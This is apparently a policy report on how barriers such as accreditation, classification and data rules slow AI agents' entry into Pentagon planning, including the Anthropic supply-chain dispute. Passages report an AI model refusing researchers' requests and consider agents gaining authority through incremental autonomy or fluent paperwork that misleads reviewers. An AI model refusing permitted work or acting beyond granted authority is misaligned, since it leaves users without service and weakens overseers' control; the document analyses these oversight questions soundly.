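The task failed at every stage. A deputy signed the order days before leaving office and named no contacts. The task then went to several wrong offices and was weeks overdue by the time Canter received it. Nobody had thought the idea through, the planned product depended on technology that did not exist, and no group was responsible for checking progress. Canter thinks automation would have improved the assignment and the analysis but would not have saved the project, and might even have made a bad idea look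 more legitimate.

He still wants to automate much of the routine work. An agent could start annual tasks, remind officers to send updates, and combine their replies in a status report. Several agents could also work at once, one looking for tasks that cannot be carried out and another alerting the offices that need to be involved. A person would remain responsible for the task throughout.

Canter's boldest suggestion is to let software leave an office out of a consultation when waiting would do more harm than going ahead. He acknowledges the political danger and would prefer older, rule-based programs for this, because people can trace how such programs reach a decision. In the brigade example, such a program might skip the air wing's staff to meet a deadline, and the planners would then overlook the fuel that the wing had reserved. The program would have decided who had a chance to object,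 even though no one had given it authority over fuel.

### Where the systems stand on the ladder

Most agents built with Agent Designer appear to do no more than summarise documents and write drafts, and none of Kelly's examples involves changing an official record. The Agent Network goes a step further by recommending options, as would Thunderforge if Scale AI builds what it has described.

Maven analyses data for its users, so it is at least on the first rung of the ladder. It may be much higher, depending on whether it can change records or pass orders to other systems. Salesforce's agents could be on any rung.

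The Pentagon says the Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which leaves the final choice to the commander. But if the network scans thousands of reports and presents three possible targets, the commander chooses without seeing the ones it left out. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon also wants the network to speed up tasks that now require manual coordination between systems and teams. Some of those tasks might need write access.

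Scale AI's plans involve more autonomy for its agents. Tadross and Jonker write of a shift from "in the loop" to "on the loop". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each action, and "on the loop" that a person supervises and can intervene. With the planning agent, an officer would watch the agent send each changed order and stop it if necessary, instead of approving each one first.

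Army Cyber Command is gradually giving its agents more autonomy. It began in April 2026 with agents for a few cyber roles and has since extended the effort to every role in a Cyber Protection Team, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that a human was still in the loop for all the agents' work. His staff decide daily and weekly what the agents may do alone, based on how well they perform.

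This is not autonomy creep as long as someone really makes each decision, but a series of small decisions can transfer more authority than anyone would have approved at the start. Eubank described a test for the next step but did not mention an end point.

An agent's place on the ladder only partly indicates its influence. Canter expects software to do best at assigning tasks, which requires write access to the system that distributes them. The analysis that worries him most requires only read access and a blank document. A permission system that monitors only changes to records would therefore subject the routing tool to more scrutiny than the agent that shapes the staff's thinking.

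### Office work and operational planning

Canter expects slower progress on classified systems because of air gaps, incompatible designs and different mission requirements. The numbers so far seem to support his forecast. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of June, and its agent-building tool started on the unclassified side. A planner who wants an agent to check a SECRET order may have to wait for that tool to reach SIPRNet or find a specialist team to build the agent.

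A headquarters in the field may have to wait even longer. Courtney notes that an AI system with an ATO for the Army's enterprise network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field.

Accounts differ on how much data AI tools can reach. Canter writes that current contracts already show AI tools working at all five stages of unclassified staff work and combining dozens of data sources, but the official who spoke to Vincent could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox. Maven had a leading language model on classified networks before the May agreements. The Pentagon wants the Agent Network to search intelligence and operational systems continuously.

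Classification therefore restricts agents most in operational planning, mainly by limiting how many people can use them for it. A system with strong backing from senior officials has to get onto a classified network only once, and much of the data it needs is already there. Office agents, such as those that draft award submissions, have been easier to accredit but are not connected to mail and databases, so for now they may have less access to their users' data than a system designed to propose targets does.

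## How long do the barriers hold a new model back?

Two events in 2026 give a rough measure of the delay. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil 203 days after its announcement, and the Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, which it had built into classified systems. The Pentagon's target for a new model is 30 days, counted from a different starting point.

### ChatGPT's route to GenAI.mil

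OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In mid-June, the company expected to launch in early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*, 2026). That date depended on certification for controlled unclassified information and IL5 (Digital Watch, *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform*). ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, about eight weeks late.

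Late certification is the most likely reason for the delay. A former defence official said that preparing a model for the platform requires security testing involving DISA and the National Security Agency, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

The count could also start in December 2025, when GenAI.mil opened with Gemini and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, as Vincent reported. By that count, ChatGPT and Grok both took nearly nine months. In February Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that ChatGPT would join Grok and Gemini on the platform, which suggests that Grok was already there. But MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* gives 31 August as the launch date for both ChatGPT and Grok.

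Claude's arrival is harder to date because sources give different years. Anthropic says the Pentagon began using it in March 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, dates its use by the US government and military to 2024. The two dates may refer to different agencies or contracts.

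| Model | Start of the count | On GenAI.mil, for data up to IL5 | On classified networks | Delay before GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (history, 2024–2025) | Unknown | Never | First of the four; exact date unknown | Not applicable |
| Gemini (history, 2025) | Unknown | December 2025 | Agreement on 1 May 2026; start of use unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT | 9 February 2026, OpenAI's announcement | 31 August 2026 | In Maven by 10 September 2026 | 203 days |
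| Grok | December 2025, officials' promise | 31 August 2026 | In Maven by 10 September 2026 | Nearly nine months |

The dates for Maven come from Emil Michael's remarks about its users. He did not say whether the models were on SECRET or TOP SECRET networks, or when they arrived. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 1 May, and its model reached Maven at most 132 days later.

### The 30-day target

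The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers in future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

ChatGPT's 203 days are almost seven times the 30-day target, but they do not show that the Pentagon missed it. The target is measured from a model's public release, while the 203 days are measured from OpenAI's announcement of a plan. If the model in ChatGPT Mil came out on 1 August, it reached military users exactly 30 days later. If it came out before the February announcement, the delay was longer than 203 days. Press reports of the launch name the products but not the model versions, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

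Adding a supplier may also take much longer than updating a model. OpenAI first had to get its service onto the platform, but how quickly it can replace the model inside that service depends on whether officials treat the replacement as a major change that needs a new authorization. The Pentagon could therefore meet the target for updates and still take most of a year to bring in a new company.

To test the target properly, the Pentagon would have to publish each version's public release date and the date staff could first use it. IL5 and classified networks would need separate first-use dates, because a model could reach one in a month and the other in a year.

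### The dispute over Claude

Claude never joined GenAI.mil because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use it. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's summary of Anthropic's account, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

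The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). It objected to a supplier restricting lawful use at all. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), it said such restrictions would put a company into the chain of command and endanger troops. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, "and not operational decision-making".

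Michael has described Anthropic's terms as much more restrictive. On CNBC in November he said the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan site. Anthropic's account implies that it once had more restrictions than the final two, so the two sides may be describing different stages of the talks.

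They disagree most deeply about who should set limits beyond those in the law. If the law already forbids everything Anthropic feared, the company's two clauses would barely restrict the Pentagon further. If the law permits some of it, the clauses would prevent the Pentagon from doing something lawful, and a private company would have made that choice for an elected government. Anthropic answers that a supplier may decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers dangerous.

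Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude its products from defence contracts.

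#### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and won one case. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under a law about adversaries compromising national security systems. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. The law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

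The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared a refusal during operations could lead to deaths.

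Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more sympathetic to Anthropic. The law firm notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its own models, which helps explain Anthropic's complaint that the ruling could apply to any government contractor.

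Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the full court had not ruled on the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

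#### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain similar limits. Principles it published in July rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the January strategy calls for "any lawful use" language in all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

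Both can be true if OpenAI's limits only restate existing law, or if their wording lets the Pentagon interpret them. For the J-5's planning agent, the rule on high-stakes decisions could matter more than the ATO because it covers the model's decisions. Whether it would stop the agent from sending an order depends on which decisions count as high-stakes under the contract.

### Replacing Claude on classified networks

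The Pentagon was slow to start the replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that on 17 March, 18 days after Trump's order, the Pentagon's AI chief Cameron Stanley said the transition would take more than a month to begin. At the time, the military was using Claude in operations in Iran. The agreements with eight other companies followed on 1 May. On 8 June, 101 days after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

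The six months ended on 27 August. Two weeks later, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of September. He also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent's report doesn't specify whether the 90% refers to systems, users or tasks.

On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* carries the same statement. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. Several described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. The BBC's sources are anonymous and Michael was defending his own project, so it remains unclear when Maven made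 the change.

If the Pentagon's statement and the BBC's sources are both right, use ended between 28 September and 5 October. In that case, the Pentagon missed its original deadline by at least a month but may have met the later deadline of 30 September that Mondaq mentions.

The statement of 5 October may also have been too broad. According to Freedom Bunker, when Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or the other purposes Anthropic refused. That answer does not rule out uses such as cyber defence. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its cyber model Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through an Amazon cloud for US government work. It is unclear whether any of those teams belong to the Pentagon.

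#### How fast approval can move under orders

The president and the defense secretary both wanted Claude removed, and several large companies were ready to replace it. The switch still took about as long as putting ChatGPT on an unclassified platform, near the lower end of the 6 to 18 months that programs usually need for an authorization to operate (ATO).

Switching models required more than approval. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "plug and play", because removing one from a system built around it is hard. Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Federal News Network also reported that people across the government considered Claude better than its rivals, and that military users were slow to give it up.

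The 220 days therefore include security reviews, engineering and reluctance, and nobody has published how long each took. The total is an upper limit on how long approval takes under orders, and the reviews alone may have been much shorter. A senior official can tell an authorizing official to sign sooner, but engineers still have to rebuild and test the connections between a model and a system like Maven.

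The planning agent would face the same problem if its headquarters depended on one supplier, because its instructions, tools and tests would have developed around one model. Keeping a second approved model ready would let the headquarters replace the first one faster, but it would have to test and update both.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose that *C(t)* is the capability of the best public model at time *t*, and that the barriers hold every model back by the same delay *D*. The headquarters then has the capability

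*H(t) = C(t − D)*.

The headquarters follows the same capability curve as everyone else, with a delay of *D*. Its capability grows at the same percentage rate, so the barriers don't permanently limit what its models can do.

The size of the gap depends on how fast models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in May 2026 that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every four months. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. If *T* is the doubling time, the public model is ahead by a factor of 2^(*D/T*):

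| Delay | Doublings missed | Public model's lead in task length | Task length at the headquarters if the public model manages 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 0.25 | 1.2 times | About 13 hours |
| 203 days | About 1.7 | 3.2 times | About 5 hours |

The difference in hours grows while the ratio stays constant. Four months later, the public model would manage 32 hours and the model at a headquarters with the longer delay about 10, so the difference would have doubled from 11 hours to 22. Staff could feel that they were falling further behind even though the delay had not changed.

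For a particular task, the important date is when a model becomes good enough to do it well, because a newer one would then add little. If a public model can first draft a usable operations order in March, the headquarters can do the same *D* days later. Models on unclassified networks can already do some of this work. In May the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks. According to Military Times, such an order traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The comparison is the Pentagon's own, and an exercise order carries less risk than a real one.

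#### Limits of the model

The 203 days are only a stand-in for *D*, because *D* should start at a model's public release. The doubling time could change, and it comes largely from tests of software work with clear right and wrong answers. Planning a brigade's move involves missing data and disputed priorities, so progress on it may be slower.

The formula also leaves out the conditions in which the model is used, such as what data it can reach and what tasks it is allowed to do. An up-to-date model that cannot open the supply database may be less useful than a year-old one that can. *C(t)* measures only capability, so a headquarters could receive a much better model and still only let it summarise reports.

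### When delay changes the path

#### Reviews that queue

The delay stays fixed only if reviewers keep up with new releases. Suppose that companies release six models a year and reviewers can clear four, in order of release. After three years, the reviewers have cleared 12 of the 18 models. The twelfth came out at the end of the second year, so the headquarters is a year behind, and the delay grows by four months every year. The barrier therefore also lowers the growth rate, because task length at the headquarters doubles every six months instead of every four.

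This could happen if the Pentagon takes on more suppliers without hiring more reviewers. Each new supplier reduces the dependence on a single model, which Michael regretted, but also gives the same reviewers more versions to check.

#### Upgrades that a headquarters skips

Reviewers can keep the queue from growing by starting on the newest model each time they finish a review. If a review takes 203 days, each model enters service 203 days old and stays until it is 406 days old. Over several years, the headquarters' models improve as fast as the public ones, but in large steps, with each upgrade roughly tripling the length of task that the planning agent can handle.

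A large jump in capability could weaken or strengthen human control. Officers who had learned where the old agent made mistakes would have to learn this again for the new one, and might trust it too early. But a large jump is also easy to notice, so a commander might use it as an occasion to decide openly what the agent may do. With small monthly improvements, that question might never come up.

#### Time that testers use

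The delay has its most lasting effect if testers use it to learn about the agent. For example, they might spend part of the 203 days on the kind of capability evaluation that Kane and Chaudhry propose, and find that the planning agent invents fuel figures when a database does not respond. Without adding to the delay, the authorizing official could then approve the agent with read access only, or require an officer to confirm every fuel figure.

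Such a condition has to outlast the model that prompted it. If the contractor installs a new version seven months later and nobody repeats the test, officials may drop the condition because it concerned the old model, or keep it after the fault has gone. Testers could check every version with a standard set of planning problems prepared before each release, which could fit within 30 days, though a full exercise with a brigade staff probably could not. If the Pentagon meets its target without preparing such tests, it will lose the time to run them.

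## Who can lift the barriers, and how far have they been lifted?

Who can lift a barrier depends on who made the rule behind it. The secretary of defense can change Pentagon instructions, but only the president can change an executive order, and only Congress can change a statute. Since 2025 the Pentagon has worked to speed up accreditation and has weakened data owners' power to refuse requests, both largely within the secretary's control, but the classification rules that keep the planning agent on one network have barely changed.

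### The strategy of January 2026

In the Department of War's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed "blockers" to eliminate, including obstacles to data sharing, authorizations to operate (ATOs), testing, contracting and hiring. He told officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war".

#### The Barrier Removal Board

The memo ordered Under Secretary Emil Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The Board can waive "non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles to higher officials for a quick decision.

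A Pentagon board can waive the Pentagon's own instructions and the local rules of services and commands, which include much of the accreditation procedure. It cannot waive an executive order, even though that is not a statute, and it cannot set aside the rules of an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon or an agreement with an ally.

No specific waiver by the Board is public. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with clearing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal" and link this work to the Board, but they do not name any requirement that it waived. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Board has excused a program from a redundant form or from a security test. Hegseth's memo does not require the Board to publish its waivers or set expiry dates for them.

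Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, criticises the Board for dealing with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He wants a permanent process for one service to accept a model that another has certified. At present each service decides for itself how much test evidence is enough, so it can ignore another service's results.

#### Data requests

Under the memo, an office that denies a data request from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must justify the denial to Michael within seven days. He can resolve the dispute or take it to the deputy secretary. The AI office can also order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines". Under the 2021 data decrees, the Pentagon's data chief could only help settle such disputes.

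The agency that owns the ammunition database would now find it harder to refuse the planning agent access without a reason. But the seven-day rule covers only requests from the AI office, so the task force would have to persuade that office to ask on its behalf. The memo also leaves open whether an agent working for a cleared officer counts as a cleared user. The power to order a release covers only reading data, and nothing in the memo lets the AI office force an owner to accept an agent's changes to its records.

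#### Cross-domain access and reciprocity

In January, Hegseth told the AI office to work with the chief information officer on faster cross-domain data access and "rapid ATO reciprocity". Nine months later, on 27 October, Michael asked an advisory board to examine whether a common or reciprocal authorization was feasible for commercial services on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study may take 12 months from its start in November, so its recommendations might not arrive until late 2027. Officials can accept each other's assessments in the meantime, but the January order evidently did not make this routine.

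#### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, while officials also use it for agreement between offices. The passage is about the speed of deployment, and either meaning fits.

If Hegseth meant agreement between offices, he was telling staff to stop waiting for everyone's consent. If he meant the behaviour of AI systems, he was accepting that an agent might sometimes do things its users did not intend. That would be a much larger concession, because an ATO does little to detect such behaviour. Either way, he ranked the two risks in the memo without estimating them. The ranking is easy to defend for an agent that drafts routine memos, but harder for one that sends orders, where a single mistake could do more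 harm than several weeks of delay.

#### The president's memorandum

President Trump endorsed the policy on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers, and to start exchanges of data and models that users on separate networks could reach.

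As a safeguard, the memorandum also requires agencies to test AI systems for reliability. It gave the director of the National Security Agency, acting for the Pentagon, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. This partly addresses Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that no office is responsible for assurance, but the memorandum doesn't name an office that must apply the methods to each new model.

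### Changes to accreditation

The Pentagon had begun to reform accreditation before Hegseth's memo. In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, ordered work on the Software Fast Track. Under the plan, suppliers would provide a list of their software's components and an independent security assessment, and automated tools would screen both. Software that passed could receive a provisional ATO without months of manual review.

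In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace the RMF's static checklists with automated, continuous checks. It has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations.

Neither reform seems to have replaced the old procedure by mid-2026. In June, senators were drafting a law to standardise the RMF across the services, and Stanley said approval could still take up to two years.

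#### AI that writes the paperwork

The Pentagon is testing AI agents that do compliance tasks and write the documents for an ATO. Stanley told the June conference that the agents would spare people having to "type out massive pages of documents every time", according to GovCIO Media. He gave no figures for the time saved.

For the planning agent, such a tool might draft the System Security Plan from the agent's code and settings. This could shorten the weeks or months a contractor spends entering evidence in eMASS. The contractor would still have to find the right authorizing official and wait for that official to work through a backlog.

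The reform could also make the official's job harder. Carroll found that officials tend to trust tidy paperwork, but once every program can generate it in an afternoon, officials will learn very little from it. Errors may also be harder to spot in a fluent description. The reform would work better if officials used the time saved to inspect the system itself.

#### Accelerated Mission Software

Newer guidance adds some checks while encouraging speed. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software". Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, signed it on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September 2026.

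The instruction encourages the use of AI to write software but treats the resulting code as "unverified input", which must go through the same reviews and security tests as code that people write. A person must approve any change that affects security or safety, and developers remain accountable for the code. Programs must record which models they used to generate or test software.

If an AI tool rewrote the code that stops the planning agent from sending orders without an officer's approval, a person would have to approve the new code, provided the program considered that code safety-critical. The rule would not apply if an administrator gave the agent more access by changing a setting, because that involves no new code.

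The instruction also requires Pentagon organisations to verify that an AI capability meets performance benchmarks before they deploy it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. This is closer to the capability evaluation that Kane and Chaudhry want than anything in a standard ATO is. Its value depends largely on the benchmarks, because an organisation could test how the planning agent handles missing data or measure only how quickly it produces a plan.

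### AI in classification decisions

The Pentagon also plans to use AI in classification itself. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. The pilot is due to begin within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions.

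Hundreds of officials are authorized to make such decisions. According to DefenseScoop, a public notice in August described outdated documents, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

The word "reference" leaves ACME's role unclear. ACME could be a register where staff look up officials' classification decisions, or it could propose those decisions. Executive Order 13526 reserves original classification for the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the authority. A person would therefore have to approve ACME's proposals unless the president changed the order. But an official who approved hundreds of proposals a day might barely review them, like the officer who always picks the planning agent's top-ranked option.

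Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both over-classification and under-classification. He agreed with Feinberg that over-classification is a problem and thought most of the information was not sensitive enough for an error to matter much. But he worried that AI might also make mistakes faster. Information could sooner reach allies with weaker cybersecurity, and an adversary could piece together a secret from many individually harmless documents. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

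ACME could help the planning agent indirectly. If it found that a port's maintenance schedule did not need its SECRET marking, an official could remove the marking, and an agent on NIPRNet might then be able to read the schedule. ACME would not let an agent on NIPRNet open material that remained SECRET.

### The legal basis of each barrier

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires agencies to protect their systems in proportion to the risk and to test that protection regularly. It does not prescribe the seven steps of the RMF, which the Pentagon follows under DoD Instruction 8510.01, issued by its chief information officer. The Pentagon can therefore replace the RMF without asking Congress, but FISMA still requires it to have a security program.

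Executive Order 13526 governs most classified information. A person may see it only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. The president can amend the order at any time, and officials can lower or remove the classification of information under their authority.

Nuclear weapons information has stronger legal protection. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and Executive Order 13526 expressly leaves it in force. The Department of Energy decides what to declassify, jointly with the Pentagon when the information mainly concerns military use. A plan to move a brigade would rarely involve such data, but an agent in a headquarters with a nuclear mission could encounter it.

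| Barrier | Legal basis | Who can waive or change it | Loosened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to secure systems | Statute: FISMA | Congress | No |
| RMF and ATO | Department instruction: DoDI 8510.01 | The chief information officer can change the procedure; an authorizing official can accept remaining risk; the Board can waive Pentagon rules | Partly, through pilots and new procedures; no waiver by the Board is public |
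| Classification and clearances | Executive Order 13526 | The president; for particular information, officials with authority over it | No, though the ACME pilot may change how officials apply the order |
| Nuclear weapons data | Statute: Atomic Energy Act | Congress; the Department of Energy can declassify data, in some cases with the Pentagon | No |
| Transfers between networks | Department instruction and national policy | The Pentagon's cross-domain risk committee, within national policy | Hegseth ordered faster access; no result is public |
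| Originator control | Executive Order 13526 and intelligence directives | The agency that produced the information | No for outside agencies; Hegseth ordered wider access to the Pentagon's own intelligence data |
| Limits on sharing with or by allies | National disclosure policy and international agreements | US disclosure officials for US data; the ally for its own | No public change |
| Refusal by a Pentagon data owner | Mostly service rules and local custom; privacy law for personal data | The owner, the AI office, Michael or the deputy secretary, within the law | Yes, under the January memo |
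| Lack of write access | Owner's rules, account settings and any ATO conditions | The owner or administrator; the authorizing official if the ATO covers it | No general change |

The AI office's new power to order the release of data does not override privacy law. A personnel database, for example, may contain medical details that the planning agent has no lawful reason to read.

### What Congress has added

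The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, mostly adds security requirements. According to Courtney, section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write an AI cybersecurity policy covering threats such as prompt injection, model tampering and data leaks. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that builds on existing Pentagon rules.

Section 1533 could affect an agent's authority more directly. It created the evaluation team whose deadline the Pentagon had missed by August, and it requires that team to set standards for performance, testing and ethical use. If the team sets them, an official could refuse the planning agent for planning badly, even if it is secure. Section 1534 requires AI sandboxes, isolated environments for experiments, which could make such faults easier to find early.

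The proposals for fiscal 2027 could both loosen and tighten limits on AI agents. The House bill published in May would create a "rapid deployment framework" to speed up the security authorization and deployment of AI models on the Pentagon's main AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. It would also set up a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Records of agents' mistakes would give officials better grounds for limiting agents, which they now largely lack.

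The Senate committee's bill would standardise the RMF across the services and establish a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A common RMF would remove one of the main reasons reciprocity fails, because the second authorizing official would find it harder to demand different controls.

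None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed a week earlier to open debate on its own bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, published on 17 November 2026, describes the bill's future as uncertain because Democrats are about to take control of both chambers.

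New powers might not change much if officials do not use them. Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that lawmakers in both chambers worried that the Pentagon had not used the flexibility Congress had given it in recent years.

### The reformers' case

Reformers argue that officials have long considered the risk of a security breach but not the harm done by delay. In a January speech, Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treated barriers to data sharing, ATOs and testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Authorizing officials are blamed mostly for breaches, so counting delay as a risk gives them a reason to weigh both.

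Slow approval can also leave staff with a less reliable model. Hegseth's memo describes new models as "smarter and more robust every day". A year-old version may have faults that its developer has since fixed, so safety is another reason to want quick updates.

Restrictions on data can cause mistakes too. Hegseth said too much military data was stuck in separate programs and called data hoarding "a national security risk". In the fuel example, access to the air wing's reservation would have shown the agent that the surplus was false.

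Reformers also expect to learn more from using a system than from reviewing its paperwork. Stanley said his office wanted to get products to "80%", find out what was broken, fix it and repeat. An officer who tries the planning agent in an exercise may find errors that a cybersecurity assessor would not look for.

Some outside experts share this optimism, including Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, that he was "very enthused" about the January strategies combined with earlier procurement changes.

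The argument for learning from use is strongest for drafting, because an officer can throw away a bad draft. Once an agent sends orders or changes supply records, people may act on its errors before anyone fixes the software. Learning from use also requires staff who record faults and have the authority to withdraw a system.

The Pentagon is short of such staff. Its responsible AI office had filled only three of 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, asked in Air & Space Forces Magazine whether the military would need a separate effort to test an AI system before using it for decisions. The magazine noted that the January strategy does not discuss trust between operators and machines.

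Kane and Chaudhry agree that removing barriers was necessary but think it was not enough. They argue that skipping evaluation can eventually slow adoption, because troops learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified and then work around it. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. This does not show that the reforms failed, but the Pentagon has yet to show publicly that they produced systems that work better in the field.

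### Which barriers would survive a crisis?

Suppose a joint task force has 12 hours to move the brigade, and its commander offers to accept whatever risk the planning agent poses.

The ATO requirement would probably be the first barrier lifted, because an authorizing official can issue a conditional approval quickly and few would want to delay the operation over missing paperwork. But the commander can accept risk only for the task force. A compromised agent on SIPRNet could expose other commands too, so DISA, which runs the network, would have grounds to refuse the connection.

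Data owners inside the Pentagon would also find it hard to refuse to share their data. Stanley said the War Data Platform took in dozens of new data feeds in real time during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He was promoting his own program and did not say whether any owner had objected. Still, the feeds suggest that the Pentagon can connect new data sources very quickly in wartime when the platform already exists.

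A commander cannot have a model installed on a classified network overnight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. It could do so because Claude was already part of Maven. A headquarters that has no agent on SIPRNet when a crisis begins would therefore probably have to manage without one.

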